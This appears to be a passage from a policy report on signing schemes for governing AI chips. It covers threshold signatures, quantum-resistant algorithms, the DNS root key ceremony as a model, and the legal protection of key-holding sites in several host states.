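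The coordinator holds no secrets, and the messages can travel over a public channel as long as the parties can authenticate them. Connolly and colleagues also describe a version without a coordinator, in which every signer sends its messages to all the others. Rival states would probably prefer this version, because no one government could stall the session by failing to relay messages.

FROST does not stop a state from signing a harmful message that it failed to read. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message's content before they respond. To check firmware, each state would have to rebuild it independently instead of accepting a fingerprint from the coordinator.

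### What goes wrong

A dishonest party can influence which key a group generates. In the example, party 3 could wait until the others had published 8 and 13 and then try different lines until it liked the resulting public key. Making everyone commit to their values before revealing them prevents this, but party 3 can still drop out at the last moment. Without its contribution, the key would be 3 + 7 = 10 and the public key 12, so party 3 can choose between two results. If it wants a key with a property that half of all keys have, its chance of getting one rises from 50% to 75%.

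Influencing a key is much less serious than knowing it. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007) showed in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* that a simple protocol is still good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures even though it lets a corrupt party bias the key. Katz observes in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most existing distributed key generation protocols either let one corrupt party bias the key or let one party prevent its creation, and proves that avoiding bias takes more than one round of messages.

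Katz studies groups with an honest majority, where protocols can avoid both problems. Two states sharing a key cannot assume an honest majority, because one dishonest state is half the group. Either state could then block the key's creation, but a state that did not want a joint key would not join in the first place.

A missing check in key generation can be far more damaging. Baird's *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* describes a flaw that could give one party full control of the private key if it used a polynomial with too many terms. In the example, party 3 has sent heights 10 and 5 to the others. After seeing their published values, it switches to the curve 2 + 9*x* + 10*x*², which has the same heights at 1 and 2, and publishes the three corresponding values. The others' checks all succeed, but party 3's secret is now 2 instead of 4.

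The joint key becomes 3 + 7 + 2 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and party 3 chose that result. Party 3 didn't need the others' secrets, because it could work out what to publish from their public values. The parties can prevent this by rejecting anyone who publishes more than *k* values, which takes one line of code.

The usual problem during signing is a party that stops cooperating. FROST produces a valid signature only if every participant in the session completes both rounds honestly. If a party sends a wrong answer, the coordinator can identify that party by checking the answer against the party's published nonce and public share value, the public counterpart of its key share. A party that never replies is harder to judge, since its network may have failed. Connolly and colleagues leave it to the application to detect refusals and mention ROAST, an additional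 protocol that keeps starting new sessions with whoever has responded. Under a 5-of-7 rule, signing can survive at most two disruptive parties, so a third session would succeed. With a list, there is no session to disrupt, because each state signs when it is ready and the collector discards any bad signature.

Threshold ECDSA has a worse record than FROST. Chips that check only ECDSA signatures cannot accept FROST's, so states that wanted to share a key for existing chips of this kind would need threshold ECDSA. ECDSA requires the signers to multiply two secrets that they hold only as shares. They do this by exchanging encrypted numbers and proving to each other that the numbers are well formed.

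Between 2020 and 2023, security researchers published attacks on several implementations, mostly in cryptocurrency software. In some, the programmers had left out one of the proofs, so a dishonest party could send a malformed number and learn part of another's share from the reply. In others, a failed signing attempt revealed one bit of the key and the software kept running, so an attacker could recover a 256-bit key after a few hundred attempts. Most of the mathematics was sound, but the protocols required many checks that were easy to omit.

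### Signatures for the quantum era

A large quantum computer could calculate a private key from an elliptic-curve public key. Adding more shareholding states or guarding the shares more carefully would not help, because the attacker would need only the public key, which is on every chip. FROST has this weakness, as Connolly and colleagues acknowledge, and so does a list of ECDSA keys. Petrie and Aarne would ideally have the chips check quantum-resistant signatures, but they do not choose an algorithm.

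Chip firmware is moving to two kinds of quantum-resistant signature. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS is older and simpler, and relies only on hash functions. The US National Security Agency accepts both, and has told operators of national security systems to use only quantum-resistant firmware signatures by 2030. Caliptra can require an ECDSA signature together with either an ML-DSA or an LMS signature, so a forger would have to break both schemes in the pair.

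An LMS key is a large set of one-time keys. If a signer uses one of them for two different messages, an attacker may be able to forge a signature on a third. A common size allows 32,768 signatures, enough for monthly policy updates for over 2,700 years, but at Petrie's rate of 23,000 licences a second the key would last less than two seconds. LMS therefore suits policy updates, and ML-DSA suits licences unless the signers batch them.

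Sharing an LMS key is awkward because the holders must never use the same one-time key twice. Under a 3-of-7 rule, two groups with no member in common could reuse one without knowing. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any two groups overlap, and an honest member of both would refuse to reuse a key. Hash functions also lack the additive structure that makes FROST easy, so the parties must either divide up the one-time secrets in advance or compute the hashes jointly, which is slow. With a list of separate keys, each state has its own LMS key and counter.

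ML-DSA is more like a Schnorr signature, in that its answer combines a nonce and a secret, but both have to be small numbers. An answer near the edge of the allowed range could reveal something about the secret, so the signer discards it and tries again. A signature takes about four or five attempts on average. Joint signers have to do this without leaking anything from the discarded attempts.

Shamir's multipliers cause another difficulty because they turn small shares into large ones, as when party 1 multiplied its 5 by 7. One way to keep the numbers small is to split the key into one piece for each blocking group and give that piece to every member of the group. Any *k* parties then hold all the pieces between them, while any *k* − 1 lack at least one. This takes 35 pieces for a 5-of-7 rule but about 55 million for a 20-of-30 rule.

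The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that standardised ML-DSA, is now collecting threshold schemes. In January 2026 it published *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), under which a threshold version of a NIST signature should produce output that an ordinary verifier accepts. By mid-October, teams had presented 60 preview write-ups in three rounds, according to NIST. The write-ups cover FROST, three versions of threshold ML-DSA and several schemes for other quantum-resistant signatures.

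| Signature type | Its position | Threshold proposals in the call |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | NIST standard, in use for firmware | Mithril, Quorus, TALUS |
| Hash-based | LMS in use for firmware | Haystack, TALH |
| FALCON | Chosen by NIST in 2022 | ATMACA |
| HAWK, UOV, MAYO | Candidates in a further NIST competition | Kettle, DUOV, Vinaigrette |

Mithril relies on "secret sharing with short shares", according to the full title given in *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*, a notice from PQShield, a company involved in the scheme. The Mithril and TALUS teams told NIST that patents or pending patents may apply to their designs, while the Quorus team reported none. States would want to settle the patent question before relying on any of these designs, especially if a company in a rival's territory owned the patent.

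None of these proposals is close to being a standard. Teams that took part in the previews may now submit full packages of a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents, but as of late November NIST had not set a deadline. Brandão and Peralta say public analysis will then support a report, which may include recommendations for future processes. Even for the older Schnorr signatures, NIST has only draft notes from August 2022 on threshold versions. The last row of the table is even further from standardization, because NIST expects the current round of its competition for additional signatures to last about two years (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*).

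Chip designers do not have to wait for threshold ML-DSA schemes. If a scheme produces ordinary ML-DSA signatures, a chip with an ordinary ML-DSA checker will accept them, provided its rules allow the new public key. States could start with a list of separate ML-DSA keys and later replace it with a shared key through a signed update.

### A choice for a few states and for many

For three to seven approvers, a signature list is better for policy updates. It uses standard algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones, and each state can generate its own key on equipment it trusts, without running a complicated protocol with its rivals. A flaw in one state's software endangers only that state's key. Most importantly, a rogue update would show whose keys had signed it, and with so few parties, the other states could act on that information.

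The drawbacks are that every approval is public and that a change of members has to reach every chip. If updates expire every month or so, chips that still run will have the new list soon enough. Each state should have an ECDSA key and a quantum-resistant key on the list, and the chip should require valid signatures from both.

The embedded off-switch is an exception. Its blocks receive enormous numbers of licences and cannot easily be updated with a new list, so a threshold key is worth the trouble there. Current chips that check only one ECDSA signature are another exception, because their boot code has no room for a list. States that wanted to govern these chips would have to use threshold ECDSA and have independent reviewers confirm that no proof was missing.

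Giving each member its own key works less well with a large membership, because members would join and leave often and some small states would guard their keys poorly. Data size would still not be a problem. For a hundred members with ML-DSA-87 keys and a 60-vote rule, the keys and signatures would take up about 540 kilobytes, which a data-centre chip could handle. A single key shared among all hundred would avoid constant changes to the list of keys, but nobody could identify the 60 states behind a rogue signature, and no quantum-resistant scheme is ready for a group that large.

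A combination would work better. The chip would hold a short list of seats, some belonging to major states and others to blocs of smaller ones, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. Each bloc would use FROST to split its seat's key among its members, so it could admit or lose members without any change to the chips. A bloc's members would keep signed records of who took part, and any remaining uncertainty about who made a rogue signature would be limited to one bloc.

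The weak point is the bloc's quantum-resistant key, which its members cannot yet share at this scale. Until they can, one trusted member or a joint office could hold that key while the members share the elliptic-curve key using FROST. A dishonest holder could then refuse to sign, but could not sign for the bloc by itself unless it could break the elliptic-curve key with a quantum computer.

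## Running a signing ceremony: the example of the internet's root key

Whether approvers keep separate keys or shares of one key, they have to take the key material out of storage, confirm what they are signing and put everything back while their rivals watch. They would do this in a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed session in which people create or use a high-value key. The best-documented ceremonies are for the root key of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), and the root key's operator broadcasts them live.

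### What the root key signs

The DNS turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, the file at the top of this system, lists who runs each top-level domain, such as .org or .jp. Someone who forged DNS answers could send people to false websites, so an extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures.

Two keys protect the root zone. The everyday key, formally the zone signing key, signs the zone file. The root key, formally the key signing key, signs only a short list of public keys, including the everyday key. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store the public half of the root key. They use it to check the everyday key, then use the everyday key to check the file.

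Verisign, an American company, holds the everyday key. It used to do its part under an agreement with the US government and now has a contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an ICANN affiliate, holds the root key and carries out ICANN's work as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). ICANN (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit public benefit corporation, formed in 1998, and is based in Los Angeles.

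### Safes, officers and recovery shares

PTI keeps the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site holds the complete private key in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign with it internally. PTI divides up the means of reaching an HSM and switching it on, rather than splitting the key itself into shares as FROST does. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out the rules, and Schlyter's *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (2010) describes the split between the two safes.

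| Role | What the person holds | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | Half of the access to the safe room | 1 |
| Internal Witness | The other half | 1 |
| Safe Security Controller #1 | The combination of the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs | 1 of 2 |
| Safe Security Controller #2 | The combination of the credentials safe | 1 of 2 |
| Crypto Officer | A metal key to a deposit box inside the credentials safe | 3 of the site's 7 |
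| Recovery Key Share Holder | A share of the key that decrypts the backups | 5 of 7, only to restore a backup |

Signing therefore takes at least seven people. PTI chose the combinations so that, if each trusted person has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that a dishonest group could complete any combination is below one in a million.

That calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. But four of the seven people are normally staff of PTI or ICANN, and their employer could order all four to cooperate. Security would then depend only on the Crypto Officers. If each has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of the seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, or one in 270. Officials from one government would be even less independent, so a chip treaty could not rely on this kind of calculation.

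### One ceremony, from request to published video

PTI normally holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between the sites. Each covers the next calendar quarter and must take place at least 33 days before that quarter starts. The one on 12 November 2026, in Culpeper, covered the first quarter of 2027 and left 50 days. A ceremony runs like this:

1. A month or two ahead, Verisign prepares a signing request, a file containing the public keys that need the root key's signature, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). It sends the file to IANA over an authenticated connection.
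2. On the day, the administrator and the witness open the safe room, and the two controllers open the safes. Staff take out an HSM. Three Crypto Officers unlock their deposit boxes and take out their credentials, which are in numbered tamper-evident bags.
3. The administrator sets the signing computer's clock by hand. No part of the signing system is on a network, so staff carry the request to it on removable media.
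4. PTI checks the request's fingerprint with Verisign through a separate channel, for example by reading it out over the phone.
5. The three officers insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time and enter a PIN. The HSM can now sign.
6. The quarter consists of nine slots of ten days, with any extra days added to the last. The HSM signs a list of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next.
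7. Officers switch the HSM off, preferably with credentials that nobody used to switch it on, which also tests those credentials. Everything goes back into the safes.
8. PTI returns the signed lists to Verisign, which checks them against the published root key.
9. PTI copies the logs onto at least two portable media and stores one copy off site.

Signing is the shortest part of the ceremony. The file names of the four signing logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) show that all four runs began within 15 minutes of one another, the first nearly an hour and a half after the scheduled opening. The 2022 ceremony where Ondřej Filip became a Crypto Officer followed a 54-page script and, by his count, took 14 people six hours. Another, in 2023, took 19 people three and a half hours.

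Afterwards, IANA published the script with the participants' annotations, the footage from three cameras, and the computer and HSM logs. It also published the signing computer's operating system with its fingerprint, so outsiders can examine the software and confirm that their copy matches. An independent accounting firm audits the whole operation every year.

### What the community representatives can stop

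The Crypto Officers and Recovery Key Share Holders are volunteers from the internet's technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires Crypto Officers to come from organisations unaffiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. PTI applies the same rule to the recovery holders.

If five of a site's seven officers refuse to take part, the HSMs there cannot sign. Five officers at each site, ten of the fourteen in all, would have to refuse to stop signing altogether. Three of the seven recovery holders could prevent PTI from restoring a backup. Any officer who sees a departure from the script can also object on camera.

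They have much less power over PTI than "three of seven" suggests. Each officer takes home only a metal key, while the credentials, the HSMs and the encrypted backups stay in PTI's buildings. The officers use a common PIN, so someone who controlled the building and forced open three boxes could probably activate an HSM, and the broken bags would reveal this only later. The recovery holders do keep their shares, but the shares are useless without the backups.

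The officers also have no say over the root zone's contents. PTI checks each requested change, and Verisign makes it and signs the file with the everyday key. If the two companies wrongly removed a country's domain, they would do so without asking any Crypto Officer to sign anything.

ICANN and PTI also write the rules. A committee of their representatives can amend the practice statement, immediately if needed to stop a security breach. In a declared disaster, PTI's management may depart from the normal controls as far as needed to sign, provided it documents and announces what it did. PTI can also generate and publish an interim root key within 48 hours.

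The officers are therefore closer to auditors than to co-owners. They make it difficult to misuse the key secretly, and misusing it openly would be embarrassing. A state that wanted a veto over chip rules would need more, starting with custody of a signing device. Both root-key sites are also under American law, which would matter to a treaty's other parties.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, staff at El Segundo were preparing for a ceremony on the 12th when the lock on a safe failed. Locksmiths drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place four days late, on the 16th. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists it under the later date and does not mention the safe. Under the current 33-day rule, PTI would still have had 12 days left before the deadline. Even if it had missed that deadline, Verisign already had enough signed lists to last until the end of March.

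The pandemic was a harder test because officers could not travel. On 23 April 2020, PTI signed for three quarters at once, through the end of March 2021. On 11 February 2021, it did the same for the rest of that year. Officers attended remotely, so on-site staff had to handle their credentials for them.

This kept the DNS running, but it weakened the officers' control. The people the officers were supposed to check were operating the credentials. And once the HSM had signed nine months of lists, officers who changed their minds in month two could no longer withhold anything. PTI's current rules allow signing far ahead in a disaster if Verisign agrees and executives at both organizations approve. PTI must then hold back the later signatures until they are within 180 days of expiring.

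An AI chip agreement would face the same choice in a crisis. Signing policy updates a year ahead would protect everyone from a lockout, but approvers would lose the power to refuse during that year. They could limit this loss by signing only extensions of the existing rules in advance.

### Changing the root key, in 2018 and 2026

Resolvers can't use a new root key until they have its public half. Many add it automatically after it has stayed in a list signed by the old key for 30 days. Others get it through a software update or from an administrator who edits a file.

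ICANN planned the first change of the root key for 11 October 2017. Weeks beforehand, it postponed the change after seeing confusing signals from resolvers, some of which apparently did not yet trust the new key. Verisign supported the delay, pointing out in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that the original design included the option to wait and that there was no urgent security reason to change the key.

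The change took place exactly a year late, on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports that disruption was minimal and came nowhere near the threshold the internet community had set for reversing the change. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) adds that resolver operators turned out to be well prepared.

PTI's rule is to replace the root key as required or after five years of operation, but both keys so far have served for eight. ICANN blamed the delay in replacing the second on the pandemic and on a move to new HSMs, which required a new key. PTI had generated a successor in April 2023, but *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, explains that PTI had to abandon it because the HSMs it was made for were nearing the end of their manufacturer's support. PTI generated another on 26 April 2024 and published it in January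 2025.

That key took over on 11 October 2026. By July, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had recognised it. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of some affected systems (JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German trade site Domain Brief, describes a few such cases. An administrator reported that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains and that email piled up. Another user found that his router's firmware contained only the old key.

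PTI prepared to reverse the change if it went badly. In August, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) covered the quarter of the change, and the HSM signed four alternative sets of lists: one to go ahead, one to keep the existing arrangement and two to reverse the change. It signed four sets again in November, because PTI can reverse the change until it revokes the old key on 11 January 2027. PTI plans to delete the old private key on 29 April and generate the next one a day later.

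Chipmakers could copy the alternative sets by issuing a new ruleset with a signed instruction to restore the previous one, for release if chips began to fail. In root signing, the choice between sets is not very contentious, but a state that disliked new chip rules might declare them faulty. The parties to a chip agreement would therefore have to vote in advance on what would trigger the restoration.

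Changing keys would be harder for chips than for resolvers, because a chip with its public key in the silicon cannot learn a new one over the network, as a resolver can. The factory would have to build in a fingerprint of the successor key and a rule for switching to it. Two successors would be better, given what happened to the 2023 key. But attestation could show exactly which chips were ready for the change, whereas ICANN had reports from only some resolvers.

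### Signing what nobody disputes

The root-key ceremony works smoothly partly because there is nothing to argue about. The officers confirm that the keys on the screen are the ones Verisign sent. Even the plan to change the signature algorithm from RSA to ECDSA, which affects every resolver that checks signatures, drew just 12 submissions in two months, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), and the critics' concerns were technical.

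A failed root key ceremony also benefits no one, since it would disrupt everyone's domain name lookups, whereas a lapse in chip rules might benefit the bloc with the most ungoverned chips.

Resolver operators can also stop relying on the root key. If ICANN misused it, they could install a different one or stop checking signatures, and the internet would keep working, though less securely. That is probably one reason other governments tolerate American control of the root key. The owner of an AI chip with a fixed public key can't replace the key or turn off the check, so the people who control the signing key have much more power, and states will demand much more control over them.

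Much of the procedure would still transfer: the published script, the signing computer kept off the network, the spare day, the second site and the separate check of the fingerprint. But the approvers' representatives could not settle the policy in the room. The governments would need to finish voting, and their engineers would need to finish rebuilding the firmware, days before the ceremony. At the ceremony, the representatives would only confirm that the fingerprint matched the one their governments had approved. A state that had voted yes could still refuse on the day, but everyone would see which state had refused.

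### Quarterly ceremonies and ten-minute updates

Dalrymple proposes that chip policies be updatable about every ten minutes. A ceremony like PTI's, in which seven people open two safes, cannot be repeated that often. PTI signs once per 90-day quarter, which contains 12,960 ten-minute periods. Even its emergency target for a new root key, 48 hours, is 288 times as long as Dalrymple's interval.

The DNS avoids the problem by using two keys. Verisign's everyday key signs the root zone daily, with little human involvement, and the root key comes out four times a year to vouch for it. Verisign (2024) publishes separate rules for its key, and PTI forbids anyone with a part in controlling one key from having a part in controlling the other. A chip agreement could use the same division:

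| | Internet | A possible version for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely used key | PTI's root key | The approvers' keys, kept offline |
| What it signs each quarter | Lists of public keys, one for each ten-day slot | A certificate naming the fast signers, the settings they may change and the permitted range |
| Fast key | Verisign's everyday key | Keys held by five duty offices, any three of which can sign at any hour |
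| Limit on the fast key | None on what the root zone may contain | Chips reject any setting outside the range |
| If a thief copies it | Forged root data, for up to 21 days after Verisign replaces the key | Changes within the range, until the certificate expires |

The fourth row matters most. The root key determines whose signature resolvers accept but doesn't limit what Verisign may sign. This is acceptable because Verisign has a contract and publishes a file that everybody can read. For chips, the duty offices would make urgent and disputed decisions, and if their certificate let them change anything, they would take over the approvers' job.

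Suppose the first-quarter certificate lets the offices set the largest permitted training run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. On 9 January a laboratory reports that models trained above 3 × 10²⁵ operations can design a dangerous weapon. Three offices lower the limit to 2 × 10²⁵ the same hour. They couldn't raise it above 10²⁶ even if somebody bribed all five offices, and a complete ban on training would need a new ceremony or an emergency rule that the approvers had already signed. The same split would work for Petrie's off-switch, which would need automated signers to handle its billions of daily licences.

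Short-lived certificates limit the harm from a stolen key. The approvers could sign 90 in one ceremony, each valid for two days, and release one a day. After a theft they would stop releasing them. PTI does something similar with its nine slots, but it gives Verisign the whole quarter's lists at once, so PTI cannot withhold the later ones. The approvers should keep the unreleased certificates. If each approver has a full set, no single one can freeze the system by withholding them, but a dishonest approver could pass the unreleased ones to the thief.

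Even if the offices sign a new limit quickly, it may not take effect quickly on every chip, because an owner can disconnect and keep the old limit until it expires. If chips stopped whenever they went a few minutes without a fresh signed message, a short network fault would halt every governed data centre. The offices could also shut down every governed chip by withholding signatures, and the certificate's range would not limit that power. The DNS kept working through a jammed lock and a pandemic because its signatures lasted for weeks and PTI could make more in advance.

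Meeting both demands requires treating some chips differently from others. Most could run on rules that last a month or more and accept faster updates when they are online. The few clusters large enough to train the most powerful models could need a fresh message every few hours. That is still much longer than Dalrymple's ten minutes, but operators could save a training run and restart it after an interruption, and an emergency limit would reach the clusters where it matters most on the same day.

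## Choosing where key shares are kept and under whose law

PTI can keep signing from its second site if a lock jams at the first, but not if the American government forbids it, because both sites are under American law. A chip agreement would need sites in several legal systems. Even then, each key share would be in a building, in a state, and on a device made by some company, and somebody has power over each of these. The same is true of a complete key held by a single approver.

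Outsiders can block the use of a key share much more easily than they can use it themselves. They can block it by cutting the power, keeping the staff out or cancelling a maintenance contract, but to use it they must obtain the officers' credentials or extract the secret from the device. Legal protection helps against both, but only when the threat comes from a state that has agreed to that protection.

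### What a host state can promise

An international organisation usually signs a headquarters agreement with the state where it is based. The IAEA's agreement with Austria took effect in March 1958 (*The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria*, IAEA, 1959). Austrian officials may not enter the premises on duty without the Director General's consent, and nobody may serve court papers or seize property there. The agency's property is immune from search and confiscation, and no authority may inspect or take its archives. The agency may also send messages in code and in sealed bags.

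The agency's premises are on Austrian soil. Austrian law applies there, and Austrian courts have jurisdiction over what people do there, except where the agreement provides otherwise. But the agency can make regulations for the site that override conflicting Austrian law. If Austria objects to a regulation, it stays in force until the dispute is settled. A signing body would want the same power, so that it could forbid staff to hand over key material and keep the ban in force while the host country contested it.

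Arbitration is slow. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two have six months to agree on a third before the President of the International Court of Justice chooses one. Two quarterly policy updates could expire before the tribunal is formed.

The agreement also requires Austria to treat the IAEA's electricity needs as equal to those of its own essential departments if supplies run short. Austria must let the agency's officials into the country, whatever its relations with their home states. It cannot end the agreement unless the IAEA agrees or moves its headquarters out of Austria.

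The agreement dates from 1957, and its definition of archives covers documents, films and sound recordings but does not mention cryptographic keys. A chip treaty should name private keys, signing devices and backups.

### Protection in other countries

A key share kept outside the host state also needs protection in the country where it is kept. The IAEA has a second agreement for this purpose, which its other members can join. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (UK Foreign Office, 1962) protects the agency's property wherever it is and whoever holds it. Even if the agency waives its immunity and lets a court hear a case, the court cannot seize its property to enforce the judgment.

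The IAEA's status list for the agreement (2025) shows 100 parties, including China, which joined in 1984, but no acceptance by the United States or France. Some parties joined with exceptions, which the IAEA publishes. Chile kept the right to expropriate the agency's property in the national interest, so a signing device there could be lawfully seized. China refused to let the ICJ settle disputes under the agreement. Any member can withdraw with a year's notice.

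People are harder to protect than equipment. Under the same agreement, a state's representative has no immunity against that state's own authorities. The agency's staff do have such immunity, but Chile and Jordan, among others, withhold it from their own citizens who work for the agency at home. A signing body should therefore staff each site mainly with people who are not citizens of the host country.

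A host state can also break its promise of inviolability. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, although international law forbade them to enter. Mexico took Ecuador to the ICJ, but only after the arrest. A signing device would have to erase its secrets if forced open, because a legal remedy would come too late.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

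A data embassy gives similar protection to computers that one state keeps in another. Estonia keeps copies of essential government data in Luxembourg, in case an attack destroys its systems at home. The two countries signed an agreement on this in June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament published it in the approval bill, *Projet de loi* (2017).

Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server room without Estonia's approval. The equipment is immune from legal process, and all stored data counts as Estonian archives, which closes the gap in the IAEA's definition. Luxembourg must protect the room to the same standard as its own facilities.

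The protection has limits that would matter for a key:

- Luxembourg may presume Estonia's approval if a fire or other emergency calls for immediate action, so a false alarm could get people into the room.
- The agreement gives no immunity to the people who run the equipment.
- Either government can end it with 24 months' notice.
- If nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative when it ends, Luxembourg must guard the equipment until a "legal representative" of Estonia appears. After a coup or an occupation, Luxembourg would have to decide who that was.

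Luxembourg's government explained to its parliament that Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy, and Luxembourg's law fills any gaps left by international and European law. Luxembourg's government also owns the building, according to the OECD. The agreement does not go as far as Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, did when he told Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction". Monaco opened a similar site in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

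The agreements with Austria and Luxembourg cover some threats to a signing site well and others not at all:

| Threat | IAEA in Austria | Estonia in Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Police enter and take the device | Forbidden without the agency's consent | Forbidden without Estonia's consent, except in emergencies |
| A local court orders its seizure | Immune | Immune |
| The host cuts off power or communications | Equal priority with essential departments | Working premises, and priority for communications like that of embassies |
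| The host keeps staff out | Austria must admit officials | Luxembourg must admit Estonia's representative |
| The host ends the agreement | Only with the agency's consent | 24 months' notice |
| The device's maker withdraws support | No protection | No protection |
| Another country puts sanctions on the staff | No protection | No protection |

### Jam v. IFC and lawsuits in American courts

The United States grants immunity to international organisations mainly through a 1945 law. *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* tested how far that immunity extends. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's Washington-based arm for lending to companies, lent $450 million in 2008 for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers, fishermen and a village near the plant sued the IFC in Washington in 2015 over the pollution, and the IFC claimed absolute immunity.

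In February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against the IFC by seven votes to one. The decision depended on a phrase in the 1945 law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but they have since lost it for commercial activities with a sufficient link to the United States. The Court held that international organisations had lost it for those activities too.

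The villagers still lost. The federal appeals court in Washington found that the core of their complaint was what had happened in India, although the IFC had approved the loan in Washington (*Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation*, D.C. Circuit, 2021). In April 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*).

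A chip owner might have a better case if an oversight body signed an update in Virginia that locked the owner's chips in Texas, because both the act and the damage would be in the United States. The owner would still have to show that the signing was commercial. American courts ask whether private parties do the same type of thing, and chipmakers routinely sign firmware. The body could answer that only governments impose binding limits on other people's machines. The body's argument is probably stronger, but a judge might order it not to use its Virginia share during the case, which would leave it with one fewer signature.

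The Supreme Court suggested solving this by writing fuller immunity into an organisation's founding treaty, as the United Nations and the IMF did. Justice Breyer, who dissented, pointed out that American courts may not apply such a clause until Congress passes a law to implement it. A chip treaty would need both the clause and the implementing law. Without them, the body would depend on the 1945 law, which allows the President to limit or withdraw any one organisation's immunities. Presidents have withheld some immunities from INTERPOL. China would be unlikely to let a shared key's protection depend on the President's discretion.

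### Pressure that never enters the building

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between the world's banks. It used to store copies of its messages at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the American centre and obtained records that included payments between Europeans. Newspapers revealed this in June 2006, and SWIFT responded by building a third centre, in Switzerland. From the start of 2010, it kept messages sent within Europe out of the American centre.

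The Treasury then needed the European Union's agreement to get those records. The European Parliament rejected the first deal in February 2010. A second deal took effect that August, and it requires the European police agency, Europol, to check each American request. The United States could still get the records after the move, but it had to negotiate for access it had previously obtained by order.

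SWIFT's first arrangement shows why it matters where backups of key shares are kept. A copy of a share is subject to the law of the country where it is stored, wherever the original is. If five parties to a 5-of-7 scheme kept their backups in the same Swiss vault, Switzerland would have physical possession of enough shares to sign.

Moving the data did not protect SWIFT from pressure on the company itself. In November 2018, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. The European Union opposed those sanctions and had forbidden European companies to comply with them, but SWIFT's directors and member banks had too much business in the United States to ignore the US government.

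The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has inviolable premises under an agreement with the Netherlands. The Netherlands has kept to the agreement, but the Court has run into trouble with the United States. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against people who work on some of the Court's cases, beginning with its prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the Court as a whole, but did not deny that Khan had been disconnected from its services.

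By the end of 2025 the United States had put sanctions on eleven of the International Criminal Court's judges and prosecutors, and the Court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German package. American sanctions bar American companies from providing services to the people named, so sanctions on a few key officers could end the support contract for a signing device in Vienna even if Austria kept its promises.

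ICANN has no immunity because it is a Californian corporation rather than an international organisation. It needs licences from the US Treasury for some dealings with people in sanctioned countries, and in 2018 a working group of its community urged it to seek a general licence. In 2014 American victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran, Syria and North Korea asked a court to seize those countries' internet domains, such as .ir, from ICANN. They lost, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the result in 2016, partly because a seizure could have harmed many people uninvolved in the case.

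The American government supported ICANN in that dispute because it wanted other countries to trust the internet's root. The government's interests might be very different in a dispute over chips. If ICANN held a share of a chip key, an American court or the Treasury could act directly against ICANN.

### The government behind the signing device

An HSM also runs firmware that its maker signs, so the maker has much the same power over it as Nvidia has over a GPU. If the maker's home government forced it to sign a version that leaked secrets, and the key officers installed that version, the government could learn the share.

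In February 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Only Apple could sign the software so an iPhone would accept it. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether such an order was lawful. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to support the state's intelligence work.

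Among the leading makers of hardware security modules, Thales is French, Entrust is American, Utimaco is German and Securosys is Swiss. The parties could reduce the danger by buying from several of them, installing only firmware updates that their own engineers had reviewed, and storing spare devices at each site. Refusing updates leaves known flaws in place, but a device that is never connected to a network is less exposed to them.

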